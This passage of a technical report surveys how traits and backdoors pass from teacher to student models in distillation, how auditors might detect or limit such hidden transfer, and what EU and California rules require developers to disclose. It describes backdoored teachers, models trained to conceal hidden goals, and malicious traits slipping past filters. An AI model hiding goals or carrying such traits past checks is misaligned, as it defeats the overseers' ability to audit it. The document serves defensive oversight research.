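Many developers won't have a file of saved hidden states, because conventional distillation reruns the teacher for every new student, as Yu and colleagues note. Saving the hidden states needn't slow the teacher much. Yu's capture software added between 0.4% and 6.8% to the running time of batch jobs. By default, the software saves everything the user selects, even if the model has to wait. Another setting skips some requests when the data arrive too fast, which would leave gaps in the record.

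Besides the complete set of teacher vectors, an auditor needs the loss, the list of paired layers and the projection as it stood at each step to reconstruct the training signal. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) applies its hidden-state loss only at the positions that count in the ordinary text loss, so the record would also need the mask that selects those positions. With a relational loss, the student has to match the teacher's distance between the two vectors in each pair, of which a 100-word passage has 4,950, so no single vector has its own target.

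Someone with the exact teacher model and text can recompute missing hidden states, but stored output distributions can be used to recover only the final hidden state, not those in the middle layers.

### What the signal adds to performance

Guigon's study is the most careful test of hidden-state matching in pretraining. The team trained students of 123 million and 735 million parameters on up to 108 billion and 168 billion tokens of web text, respectively, with a Gemma 3 teacher of 3.4 billion parameters. Some students learned only from the teacher's logits, others matched its middle layer at the same time, and a third group matched the middle layer for the first 1% to 5% of training before switching to logits. The team compared the methods at equal computation. The table shows each method's lowest average loss on unseen web text.

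| Training | 123M student | 735M student |
|---|---|---|
| Web text without a teacher | 3.063 | 2.639 |
| Logits | 3.005 | 2.609 |
| Logits and hidden states together | 3.005 | 2.608 |
| Hidden states first, then logits | 3.000 | 2.607 |

Adding the teacher's logits lowered the smaller student's loss by 0.058. Matching hidden states first lowered it by another 0.005. This small gain appeared at every combination of settings the team compared, but was largest where training on logits had gone badly. On six other tests, no method was consistently best. The team couldn't do enough repeated runs to test for statistical significance. It suggests that early matching may simply give the student a better starting point.

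Yu's team found a larger gain on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the best of four endings to a passage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on half the questions, which raised its score on the other half to 76.95%. They then built three students from its layers.

| Training | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.02% | 26.46% | 41.80% |
| Training questions without a teacher | 29.53% | 42.99% | 57.20% |
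| Logits | 33.75% | 52.15% | 62.79% |
| Logits and hidden states | 36.18% | 55.14% | 64.75% |

Hidden states added between 2.0 and 3.0 points of accuracy. Yu's team reported a single accuracy figure for each setting, without a margin of error, and ran the comparison mainly to show a use for their capture software.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Yu's students started as pieces of the teacher, so their hidden states already had roughly the same form as the teacher's. Guigon's students started from random parameters, so they also had to learn to translate between their hidden states and the teacher's. Guigon and colleagues also suspect that many earlier studies overstated the benefit by ignoring the extra computation or by tuning the new method more carefully than the logit baseline.

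Elsewhere the benefit depends on the task. In Dhakal's tests, the smallest GPT-2 student averaged 17.56 with reverse KL alone, 20.38 with squared-error matching and 21.12 with DistillLens. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* reports that hidden-state matching was the best of eight methods for a model that recognises emotions. But *Token Distillation* (2025), which teaches models new vocabulary, found no significant difference between matching hidden states and matching logits, which averaged 64.6 and 64.5 on biomedical tests.

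A developer pretraining a small model from scratch would therefore probably lose little by leaving out the signal that is hardest to audit. Someone shrinking an existing model by removing layers might have more reason to keep it.

### Direct evidence on traits

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from image classifiers. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) tested teachers with a backdoor that made them assign any image containing a faint pattern to one chosen class. Students of three architectures then learned from each teacher on clean images by matching its output probabilities, its hidden states or its relations between images. The table shows how often the pattern made the students choose that class.

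| Signal | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 93–99% | 70–81% |
| Hidden states | 89–100% | 92–99% |
| Relations between images | 61–98% | 79–96% |

The same pattern fooled students of clean teachers less than 5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, matching outputs transferred nearly all of the backdoor, so matching hidden states could add little. On ImageNet-50, matching hidden states transferred more of the backdoor in all three students, even though they classified only 63% to 69% of clean images correctly, compared with 75% to 76% for students that matched outputs. When Wang and Zhao instead used a visible white square on CIFAR-10, it fooled students 75% of the time after they matched outputs, 87% after they matched hidden states and 91% after they matched relations.

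The gap on ImageNet-50 may not carry over to language models. The fifty class probabilities can't determine a hidden state with hundreds of numbers, so matching the hidden state adds a great deal of information. Matching a language model's final hidden state would add much less, because the full table of next-token probabilities usually determines that state.

How much passes through hidden states also depends on the trait. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, tested three kinds of backdoor on another image set, CIFAR-100. After hidden-state distillation, the triggers worked on students 94–96%, 74–77% and 21–24% of the time. The most successful backdoor was designed to survive this kind of distillation. The comparison included no students trained to match outputs.

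The choice of layer can affect how well a property passes from teacher to student. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher to ignore changes in colour, and it gave the same answer for 92.5% of images after their colours changed. The figure was 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher and 82.1% for one that matched the teacher's outputs, although neither saw altered colours in training. Matching a middle layer didn't pass on the property effectively, but matching deeper layers worked better.

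In a test with handwritten digits, the middle layer gave the best results. The teacher and its students had the same architecture, but the teacher was trained on grey and coloured digits and the students only on grey ones. In the space around coloured digits, the overlap between a student's classifications and the teacher's was 0.42 without distillation, 0.67 after matching outputs and 0.80 after matching hidden states.

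Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of all three signals for language models. Mansurov et al. and Dubiński et al. compared sampled text with output distributions, but none of their students matched hidden states. Nobody seems to have run a direct test in latent reasoning either, where a model works through a problem in its hidden states instead of writing out the steps. A developer can train such a model to imitate one that reasons in words, and an overseer would then have no written reasoning from the student to check.

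### Why a trait might pass, or get lost

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that students can pick up a teacher's steering vector from number lists. Matching hidden states should transfer that vector far more directly, but this is an inference from how models represent traits, and there is no direct evidence for it.

Suppose a teacher and student share a base model, and the teacher's trait adds (0.2, −0.1) to each of its hidden states. Where the student has (2, 1), the teacher has (2.2, 0.9), and where the student has (0, 3), the teacher has (0.2, 2.9). The difference is (0.2, −0.1) at both positions, so matching the teacher's hidden states moves the student towards the trait at every position, whatever the text is about. A student trained on sampled text would have to infer the same vector from thousands of noisy samples. Real traits aren't this constant, but matching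 hidden states should still have an advantage.

A projection could undo it, because many projections add a constant vector $b$ after multiplying by the matrix, giving $W h_S + b$. In the example, training could set $b$ to (0.2, −0.1), which brings the loss to zero without changing the student. The developer discards the projection after training, which also discards the trait. A relational loss that used Euclidean distance would not detect this vector, since moving every point by the same amount leaves the distances unchanged.

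Differences in architecture could also limit what a student picks up from its teacher. Ojha's team made images that fooled a particular teacher and tried them on its students. When both models were convolutional networks, the images fooled distilled students more often than students trained without the teacher. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, distillation made no clear difference, whether the student had matched outputs or hidden states. Even if a student copies a hidden-state vector exactly, its later layers may respond to it differently from the teacher's.

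Transfer is most likely when the student is a copy of the teacher's base model, or a shortened version of it like Yu's, because the student's hidden states can match the teacher's without a projection. Transfer to a narrow student trained from scratch is harder to predict. Developers usually match output distributions too, so a trait that the projection absorbs could still reach the student through the probabilities.

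### Turning activations into words

The logit lens is the simplest way for an auditor to read hidden states, since it uses only the model's own output matrix. If a middle layer of the earlier four-animal toy model has the hidden state (0, 2), the lens gives "cat" and "owl" 44% each, and "dog" and "fox" 6% each. A reader might conclude that the model was considering cats.

That conclusion assumes the middle layer stores information in the same form as the last one. If a later layer swaps the two numbers, the state becomes (2, 0), and the 44% belongs to "dog" instead of "cat". The lens reading, though calculated correctly, was then misleading about what the model would do next.

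Anyone with the vector and the matrix will get essentially the same table from the lens, which is an advantage in a record. In DistillLens, these tables are the training targets, so they faithfully record what the student had to match, even if the words in them are hard to interpret. Dhakal tested the quality of the students' answers, but not whether a person could find a trait in the tables.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into parts that people may be able to name. It is a separate small network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

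$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. In an invented example, the unfinished sentence about a favourite animal might give 3.1 times an "animals" direction plus 0.8 times a "night" direction, plus a remainder. People or another language model label each direction by looking at passages in which it is strong.

The auditor can calculate the remainder exactly, but its size doesn't show whether it matters. A trait can be a small, steady shift that barely affects the reconstruction error, so the dictionary may have no direction for it. The labels are also hypotheses that could be wrong, even though the strengths are repeatable measurements. For example, a direction labelled "animals" might respond to lists or to children's books.

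Other tools describe hidden states in whole sentences. A developer trains a language model to take another model's hidden state as input and answer questions about it, using examples with known answers. The auditor could then ask what information the hidden state contains about the teacher's preferences.

The description is the easiest output to read but the riskiest to use as a record. The describing model can produce a plausible sentence without having detected anything, and the sentence may reflect the topic of the text rather than anything about the teacher. One check is to run a similar model without the suspected trait on the same text and give its hidden states to the describing model. If the description is the same, it isn't evidence of the trait.

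Accurately naming the subject of a passage wouldn't make any of these tools reliable for this job, since the auditor can usually read the passage. A better test would be to plant different traits in several teachers and none in others, then see whether someone who doesn't know which teachers have which traits can identify the traits from the vectors. Whatever the result, the auditor should keep the original vectors, the words the tool produced and the exact version of the tool, so that someone with a better tool can reread the vectors.

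## Detecting and limiting hidden transfer

People can't reliably find a trait by reading text, probability tables or hidden states, so most detection methods depend on how a model responds to the data. An overseer who suspects a particular trait can replace some of the teacher's answers and retrain, or compare logged top-K probabilities with those of a similar model. Researchers have also tried to find traits without knowing in advance what to look for, to elicit them from a trained student, and to change training so that the student picks up less of a trait. Most of these experiments use small models and simple traits such as a favourite animal.

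### Comparing students trained on different tasks

Many defences against subliminal learning work only if the developer knows which trait to look for. Developers can test for a known trait directly, so traits that nobody has thought of are the greater worry. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents STIFLE, a method for finding such traits. It relies on the assumption that a trait has much the same effect on everything the teacher writes, while tasks differ in how much they draw on the teacher's abilities.

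An overseer can collect files that one teacher wrote for several unrelated tasks and fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each. Subtracting the base model's parameters from each student's shows how much every parameter changed. The overseer then looks for a direction in parameter space along which all the students moved by a similar amount.

Suppose there are three files and only two directions, one for the trait and one for an ability. (These figures are invented.)

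| Direction | Number lists | Code | Summaries | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.0067 | 150 |
| Ability | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |

The average update has a component along the ability that is six times as large as its component along the trait, but after dividing by the variance, the trait component is 200 times as large as the ability component.

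With real updates, nobody knows the directions in advance, so STIFLE does the division for all of them at once:

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update, and the matrix $S$ records how the individual updates vary around it.

Egan's team prove that $\hat{u}$ points close to the trait under three conditions. The trait must push every update the same way and vary much less than any ability. Its strength must not rise and fall with an ability from file to file. Finally, the changes peculiar to single tasks must roughly cancel out in the average. The share of $\hat{u}$ that points away from the trait is then at most about

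$$\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{ability}}}\right)^2$$

where $\rho$ is the variance divided by the square of the mean. In the example, these values are 0.0067 and 0.22, so the limit is about 0.1%.

The team tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B teachers, each given a system prompt to love one of nine animals. Each teacher wrote files for ten tasks, including number lists, code, maths solutions, news summaries and lists of colours, minerals and first names. Filters removed references to the animal. An AI judge rejected more than three quarters of the lion-loving teacher's lists of first names, often because they included Lionel or Leo. Students picked up these preferences to widely varying degrees. The whale-loving teacher's news summaries made its student name whales almost every time, while the giraffe-loving teacher's summaries had no effect.

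For each task, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from the other nine students and subtracted it from the tenth student's update. Subtracting some or all of it brought the preference back to about the original model's level without harming performance on the task. (They had no suitable measure of performance for code.)

Subtracting the direction once removes a trait without revealing what it is. When the team subtracted roughly five to eight times that amount, the models mentioned the teacher's animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. An overseer would notice mentions of whales, for example, without having thought to look for them. The animal's appearance is odd, because subtracting the direction more than once pushes the model the opposite way from training. Once the overseer knows the trait, they still have to write a test for it to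 decide how much to subtract.

STIFLE always produces some direction, whether or not the teacher has a trait. With about 20 million trainable parameters, the nine updates will align in some direction by chance. Fine-tuning may also change every student in some harmless way, for example by making its answers shorter. Egan and colleagues therefore treat the result as something to inspect, not as proof of a trait. They don't report a test on a teacher without a trait, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

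The method could also miss a trait that shows in only some tasks. Egan's team argue that such a trait is less of a threat because students are less likely to inherit it reliably. That argument is reasonable for a trait like a favourite animal, but not for a backdoor, which can do serious harm even if it rarely shows. The experiments included no backdoors, and the teacher had the same system prompt for every task, which made it easy for the trait to show consistently.

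### Checking the gradients of a file

STIFLE needs a training run for every file, but Hadley and Gultepe tested a check that needs no training. They ran an unmodified model over a teacher's number lists and calculated the average gradient at one layer, which shows how the hidden states would have to change to make those numbers more likely. If someone added a steering vector to the teacher's hidden states while it wrote the lists, this gradient should point roughly along the same line as the vector.

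In Gemma 2B, the gradient for each animal's file lined up clearly with that animal's vector. When Hadley and Gultepe added the gradient direction to the model's hidden states as a steering vector, the model became moderately more likely to name the animal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the match was weaker and adding the gradient had no consistent effect. Chen's analysis of the first training step would predict an imperfect match.

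The difference between the model's average hidden states on 512 lists from a biased teacher and on 512 lists from the unbiased model showed no sign of the animal.

The gradient check failed completely when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt instead of a steering vector. A steering vector makes the same change everywhere at one layer, whereas a prompt affects every layer in ways that depend on the text. A trait that arose during ordinary training might be just as hard to find.

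Hadley and Gultepe also knew the correct vectors in advance, and they doubt that they could have identified the animals otherwise. An overseer would have to prepare a vector for every trait worth checking, would miss any trait not on the list, and would probably have to repeat the work for each model. When the researchers added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, preferences passed 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. This suggests that the links between animals and numbers are largely accidents of a particular model's weights, although they tried only one version of the test.

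### Comparing the student with its base model

An overseer who has the student's weights may not need the training file. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned models and the models they came from on 10,000 ordinary passages unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the middle layer's hidden states for the first five tokens of each passage, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences over all the passages to get one vector for each token position.

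The team converted these vectors into words with the logit lens and a related tool called Patchscope. To exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning had changed, they also added a multiple of each vector to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answered everyday requests.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the results, asked both models up to five questions and guessed what the fine-tuning had been for. It identified at least the general subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences identified it for 39%.

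Only one of the 33 models had acquired its trait subliminally. It was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that Cloud's team had trained on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The converted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the vector added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text that mentioned "a cozy cat coffee". The agent identified the preference for cats without querying either model.

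Hadley and Gultepe had less success with students of prompted teachers. They averaged the changes in a student's hidden states and converted the average into words. This gave clear results for students of steered teachers, such as several spellings of "cats", but mostly meaningless words for students of prompted teachers, even though those students had also acquired their teachers' preferences. The two studies averaged over different text, which may partly explain the disagreement.

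More varied training data would make this test less reliable. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting to a dataset whose examples all have something in common. When they mixed ordinary text into data that taught models false facts, even one ordinary passage for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent could on average identify more than the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Developers usually distil on broad mixtures of data, so this test could easily miss a trait that a student picked up in a large run.

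### Questioning a student about its teacher

Some models may hide a trait when an auditor asks about it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) proposes distilling such a model into a student and questioning the student instead. This could work if the trait passes to the student faster than the tendency to conceal it.

They used 14 teachers from AuditBench, a set of models built for testing audits. Each was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had a hidden quirk, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained not to reveal it. The students started as the original Llama-3.3-70B and learned from their teachers' answers to everyday requests. At each position, the students were trained to match the teacher's 20 highest token probabilities. The loss also had one entry for the total probability of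 all other tokens, which avoids the distortion caused by rescaling the 20 probabilities to sum to 1.

The researchers then asked each model 50 questions, such as what made it different from other AI assistants. The table gives the average share of answers that described the hidden quirk, under three system prompts.

| System prompt | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a name | 4% | 16% |
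| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness | 7% | 40% |
| Tells the model to state its goal plainly | 22% | 65% |

The student figures come from the best of 35 copies saved during training, but luck explains little of the gap. Giving the teachers the best of 35 attempts would raise their rate from 22% to only about 26%. For some quirks, the students' rate rose and then fell. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that these students learned the quirk before they learned to conceal it, so an overseer would need to question copies from throughout training.

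Students trained on output distributions described the quirks more often than students trained on sampled text. The difference was largest for quirks that rarely showed in the teachers' answers, such as inventing citations about AI safety. Even with sampled text, removing every answer that showed the quirk made no significant difference. One teacher became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on, a quirk that can't show in a file of single replies. Its student still described the quirk in more than 80% of answers under the most direct prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

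A model's confession to a hidden goal doesn't prove it has one, because the direct prompt leads even ordinary models to invent a goal. The researchers had another AI model read 50 answers from the student of a teacher with no quirk, without telling it what to look for. It correctly concluded in only 18% of trials that there was no hidden quirk. When the teacher did have a quirk, three answers were enough for it to identify at least the topic in 78% of trials with students and 38% with teachers. With 50 answers, it described the quirk exactly more often for teachers (62%) than for students (49%). Distillation therefore helps an auditor identify a quirk's topic from a few answers, but the details may be easier to get from the teacher.

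The student also needs to be closely related to the teacher. Students built on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B described the quirk in only 18% of answers, fewer than the teachers did. The method also worked poorly on teachers that had learned concealment through a different kind of training, raising the rate only from 0.3% to 7%. These teachers may have contained little information about their own quirks, or may have passed on a stronger tendency to conceal them. When Prasanna and colleagues tried a teacher with a backdoor, the backdoor didn't pass to the student, so questioning the student would have missed it.

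### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Developers can also try to prevent the transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues propose liminal training, which penalises the student for moving away from its original output distributions early in training:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda(t)\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{original}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero over the other two. The developer doesn't need to know the trait or have access to the teacher, but must also run the original student on every training example. A temperature of 2 softens both sets of probabilities.

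The researchers tried this on the five models from their experiments with number lists and maths solutions. The table shows average gains in percentage points.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the teacher's animal, after number lists | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Probability of the teacher's animal, after maths solutions | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Maths accuracy, after maths solutions | +23.0 | +22.2 |

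The effect on maths varied by model. Gemma-3-4B picked up less than a third as much of the preference and did slightly better at maths. Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its improvement in maths, although it had picked up little of the preference to begin with. Rewording the prompts or freezing some of the student's layers gave less consistent results.

To test the timing of the penalty, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths solutions that GPT-4.1 nano had written in French, then questioned the student in English. Anyone reading the file would have noticed the French, so this tested the penalty, not hidden transfer. An imperfect language classifier labelled 5.5% of the original student's answers as French, and the student got 29.3% of the maths problems right.

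| When the penalty applied | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass, then fading (liminal training) | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Throughout, at full strength | 4.3% | 38.2% |

An early penalty worked much better than a late one. But the figures for French and the animals are averages over all of training, and an early penalty would lower them even if it only delayed the trait. A trait could also return once the penalty has faded, so a developer should test the finished student too. Yanagisawa and colleagues couldn't reliably pass misalignment to these students, so they don't know whether liminal training would stop it.

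### Penalising movement towards a known trait

A developer who knows the trait can restrict the student much less. Liu and colleagues start by writing questions with possible answers, some of which show the trait. They measure how the original model's probabilities for these answers change when a system prompt gives it the trait, and combine the changes into a single score. During training, they recalculate the student's score every five steps, without that prompt. If the score has moved by $d$ since the start, the loss is

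$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\left[\max(0,\, d-\tau)^2 + \max(0,\, -d-\tau)^2\right]$$

The threshold $\tau$ allows for ordinary variation. If $\tau$ is 0.2, a movement of 0.15 adds nothing to the loss, while a movement of 0.5 adds $0.09\lambda$.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B students gave the teacher's animal or a malicious answer after training on number lists.

| Trait | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
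|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the number lists by at most 0.14 percentage points for Qwen and by about four points for Llama-3.1-8B students with animal preferences. Liu's team also tried a KL penalty that restricted all of the student's outputs, but getting malicious answers below 6.4% with it lowered accuracy by about 12 points. This comparison didn't include liminal training's fading schedule. The accuracy figures measure how well the students reproduced the lists in the training file, so they are weak evidence of how much the penalties would impair a useful skill.

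One control raises doubts about why the penalty works. Liu and colleagues built a second score from the same questions but shuffled the animal labels, so that it no longer measured a preference for owls. Penalising movement in this shuffled score still reduced the owl preference from 15.4% to 2.6%, close to the 2.0% achieved with the correct score. Penalising a random direction at right angles to the owl score reduced it only to 13.0%. Perhaps restricting the student's answers about animals is enough, even if the restriction isn't aimed at owls.

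The penalty can also cover more than one trait. When a teacher was both malicious and fond of owls, penalising two scores together reduced malicious answers from 43.1% to zero and the owl preference from 21.3% to 1.7%. But the developer has to list the traits in advance, and a trait could still develop in a way that the chosen questions don't measure.

### Naming the trait or repeating fewer examples

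Prasanna and colleagues also looked for ways to pass on a useful skill without an unwanted trait. Their teacher was Qwen3-30B, with a system prompt telling it to love owls, wolves or elephants, and their student was Llama-3.3-70B. The student trained on 16,000 of the teacher's answers to everyday requests and olympiad maths problems, after filters removed references to the animal. Its maths score rose from 40% to 77%, though about 15% of the gain came from learning the required answer format. Its preference for the teacher's animal rose from 1% to 34%, a large effect for two models from different families.

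The researchers first tried inoculation prompting, in which the developer uses a system prompt to ask the student for the unwanted trait during training, then removes the prompt. Since the prompt already makes the student behave more like the teacher, training should change its default behaviour less. A prompt telling the student that it loved the teacher's favourite animal greatly reduced the transfer and barely affected the improvement in maths. Vaguer prompts, such as one about loving animals in general, worked less well. A developer who guesses the wrong trait would therefore get little protection.

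The other approaches don't require a guess:

| Training data | Preference for the teacher's animal | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, used 16 times | 2% | About the same |
| Prompts reworded | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded a section at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Answers reworded in one go | 5% | 53% |

Replacing some of the teacher's answers with the student's own reduced the improvement in maths along with the preference, so it offered no real advantage.

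Training repeatedly on fewer examples worked best among the methods that don't require naming the trait. Prasanna and colleagues suggest, but aren't sure, that the student memorises particular wordings instead of learning the faint pattern behind them. Chen's work on sampling noise is consistent with this, since repeating examples adds no new samples from the teacher. The student still learns the maths because each worked solution shows the method explicitly.

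This protection may not extend to output distributions, since Tang's Pythia students needed the distributions for only a few hundred distinct texts to pick up a preference. Even with sampled text, 1,000 examples could be enough to pass on a stronger trait than a favourite animal.

### What access each method needs

Most of these methods need the weights of the student or its base model, but none needs the teacher's. An outsider who can only send prompts to a finished student can't use any of them.

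| Method | Must the overseer know the trait? | Access needed | Signal tested for hidden transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIFLE | No | Base model's weights and one teacher's files for many tasks | Sampled text |
| Gradient check | Yes, or have it on a list | Base model's weights and the training file | Sampled text |
| Activation differences | No | Weights of the student and its base model | Sampled text |
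| Questioning a new student | No | Teacher's answers, preferably with top-K probabilities, and its base model's weights | Sampled text and top-20 distributions |
| Liminal training | No | Control of training and the original student's full distributions | Sampled text |
| Penalty on a known trait | Yes | Control of training and the original student's probabilities for chosen answers | Sampled text |
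| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Control of training | Sampled text |
| Fewer examples, repeated | No | Control of training | Sampled text |

None of the experiments trained students to match hidden states, and only the questioning experiments used output distributions. This matters most for the changes to training, because a penalty strong enough to counter the noisy signal from sampled text might be too weak against full distributions. STIFLE and activation differences could in principle work with any training signal, because they are based on how the student changed rather than on the targets it was trained to match.

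## Records and disclosure rules for AI-generated training data

An overseer can use these methods only if the developer kept the right files and will share them. Three current sets of rules deal with AI-generated training data: the EU's template for public summaries, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and California's AB 2013.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a section on synthetic data that explicitly includes distillation. A developer that created such data ticks a box, selects the data type (text, image, video, audio or "other"), and names any general-purpose models on the market that generated it. The developer need only describe other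 models, including its own unreleased ones. These other models include many teachers, such as specialist models that a developer trains only to merge into a student.

The template has no field for the type of training signal, so a developer who trained on full output distributions would presumably tick "text", as would one who trained on sampled text. On-policy distillation fits the form badly because the fields are for models that generated data, and here the student generated the text. The section's reference to distillation suggests that the developer should name the teacher anyway, but a developer who read the fields literally could leave it out.

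Another gap is that a developer who downloads a collection of another model's answers reports it as a public dataset, and that section of the template has no field for the model that wrote them. Readers can follow the link to a large dataset and check, but the template accepts a general description of a small one, even though small files have passed on traits in several experiments.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further, but it is voluntary and its documentation is mostly confidential. Its transparency chapter includes a form on which developers describe, in a recommended 300 words, the "models and methods used to generate synthetic data" and how they obtained and selected all their other data. Developers also give a general description of the training process, for which the sample answer mentions the cross-entropy loss. A careful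 developer would probably mention distillation on output distributions there, though the form doesn't specifically require it. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can see these two answers only if the AI Office requests them.

California's AB 2013 requires much less disclosure. Under the current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, developers must state whether they used synthetic data generation and may explain why. They must give the sources or owners of their datasets, but a company that generated its own data could name itself.

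| Rule | Existence of synthetic data | Teacher's identity | Type of signal | Who can read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | Yes | Name if on the market, otherwise a description | No | Anyone |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer includes it in a general description | EU and national authorities, on request |
| California AB 2013 | Yes | No | No | Anyone |

The AI Office began enforcing the EU duties on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A provider that breaks the summary rule can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers received the AI Office's first formal requests for information on 24 August,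 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

Enforcement seems to have had some effect. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Their research group, the AI Accountability Lab, now lists 80 on its website, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The site also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the group found none.

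### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release. It lists GPT-5, "o-series models" and "GPT-4 family models" as sources of synthetic data. Each of these labels, except perhaps GPT-5, covers several models, and none identifies a checkpoint. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models" but doesn't name them. The summary therefore shows that third-party models helped write the training data, but not which models, how much they wrote, or whether GPT-5.2 learned from their text or their output probabilities.

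Anthropic discloses less about its teacher models. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and its *Transparency Hub* entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 both include the phrase "synthetic data generated by other models". AI Accountability Lab found in *Claude Opus 5* that the EU summary for that model doesn't list the models that generated its synthetic data either.

The California disclosures are even vaguer. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's and found that both give only broad categories of data, including synthetic data. The opening description of data sources in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has one sentence on synthetic data, which confirms only that the company uses it.

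Mistral's technical report on Ministral 3 and DeepSeek's on V4 both describe the teachers and give the loss. AI Accountability Lab graded the EU summaries for Ministral 3 at C for both transparency and usefulness, and the one for DeepSeek-V4 at D+ for both. Those grades cover the whole summary, including web data and copyright, so they don't assess distillation disclosure alone. Still, a technical report is the better place to start when trying to find out which signal a student learned from.

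### A record for one distillation run

The experiments on hidden transfer justify keeping much fuller records than any of these rules require. The table lists the records a developer could keep for a student model trained on one billion tokens, and what an auditor could do with each.

| Item | Approximate size | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher checkpoint, its base model and its own teachers | 28 GB for each model of 14 billion parameters | Recompute missing probabilities and hidden states; see whether teacher and student share a base model |
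| Student before and after training | 28 GB for each copy of the same size | Compare hidden states and look for what changed |
| Prompts, including system prompts, and sampled text | 4 GB | Count unusual tokens; replace some answers and retrain |
| Mask showing which tokens counted in the loss | 0.125 GB | Find a trait that comes from the choice of tokens |
| Filter rules and rejected items | 1.3 GB if the filter rejects a quarter of the text | Find missing prompts or a rising rejection rate |
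| Top-32 probabilities | 128 GB | Find words that the teacher favours but never wrote |
| Layers matched and copies of the projection | 3.3 MB per copy for a 640-to-2,560 projection | Reconstruct the hidden-state targets |
| Loss, settings, data order and random seeds | Usually a few megabytes | Repeat the run, or vary the seed |

The estimate for the probability tables allows 128 bytes per position, including two for each token ID. Two bytes can identify only 65,536 tokens, so Ministral 3's larger vocabulary needs three, which raises the total to 160 GB. That would still fit on an ordinary laptop, but full distributions or hidden states would need many terabytes.

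System prompts are easy to overlook. In the original owl experiment, the teacher model's preference for owls came entirely from its system prompt. A developer who saved the model, the requests for numbers and the replies without saving that prompt would have lost the only readable evidence of the trait.

Records of the teacher's lineage should go back more than one step. If an older model wrote the text that trained the teacher, the older model may be the source of a trait found in the student, and an auditor who tested only the teacher's base model wouldn't find that source. An outsider who distils through an API usually can't save a checkpoint of the teacher. Since the company may later change or withdraw the model, the best available record is the exact model name, the dates, the settings and every reply.

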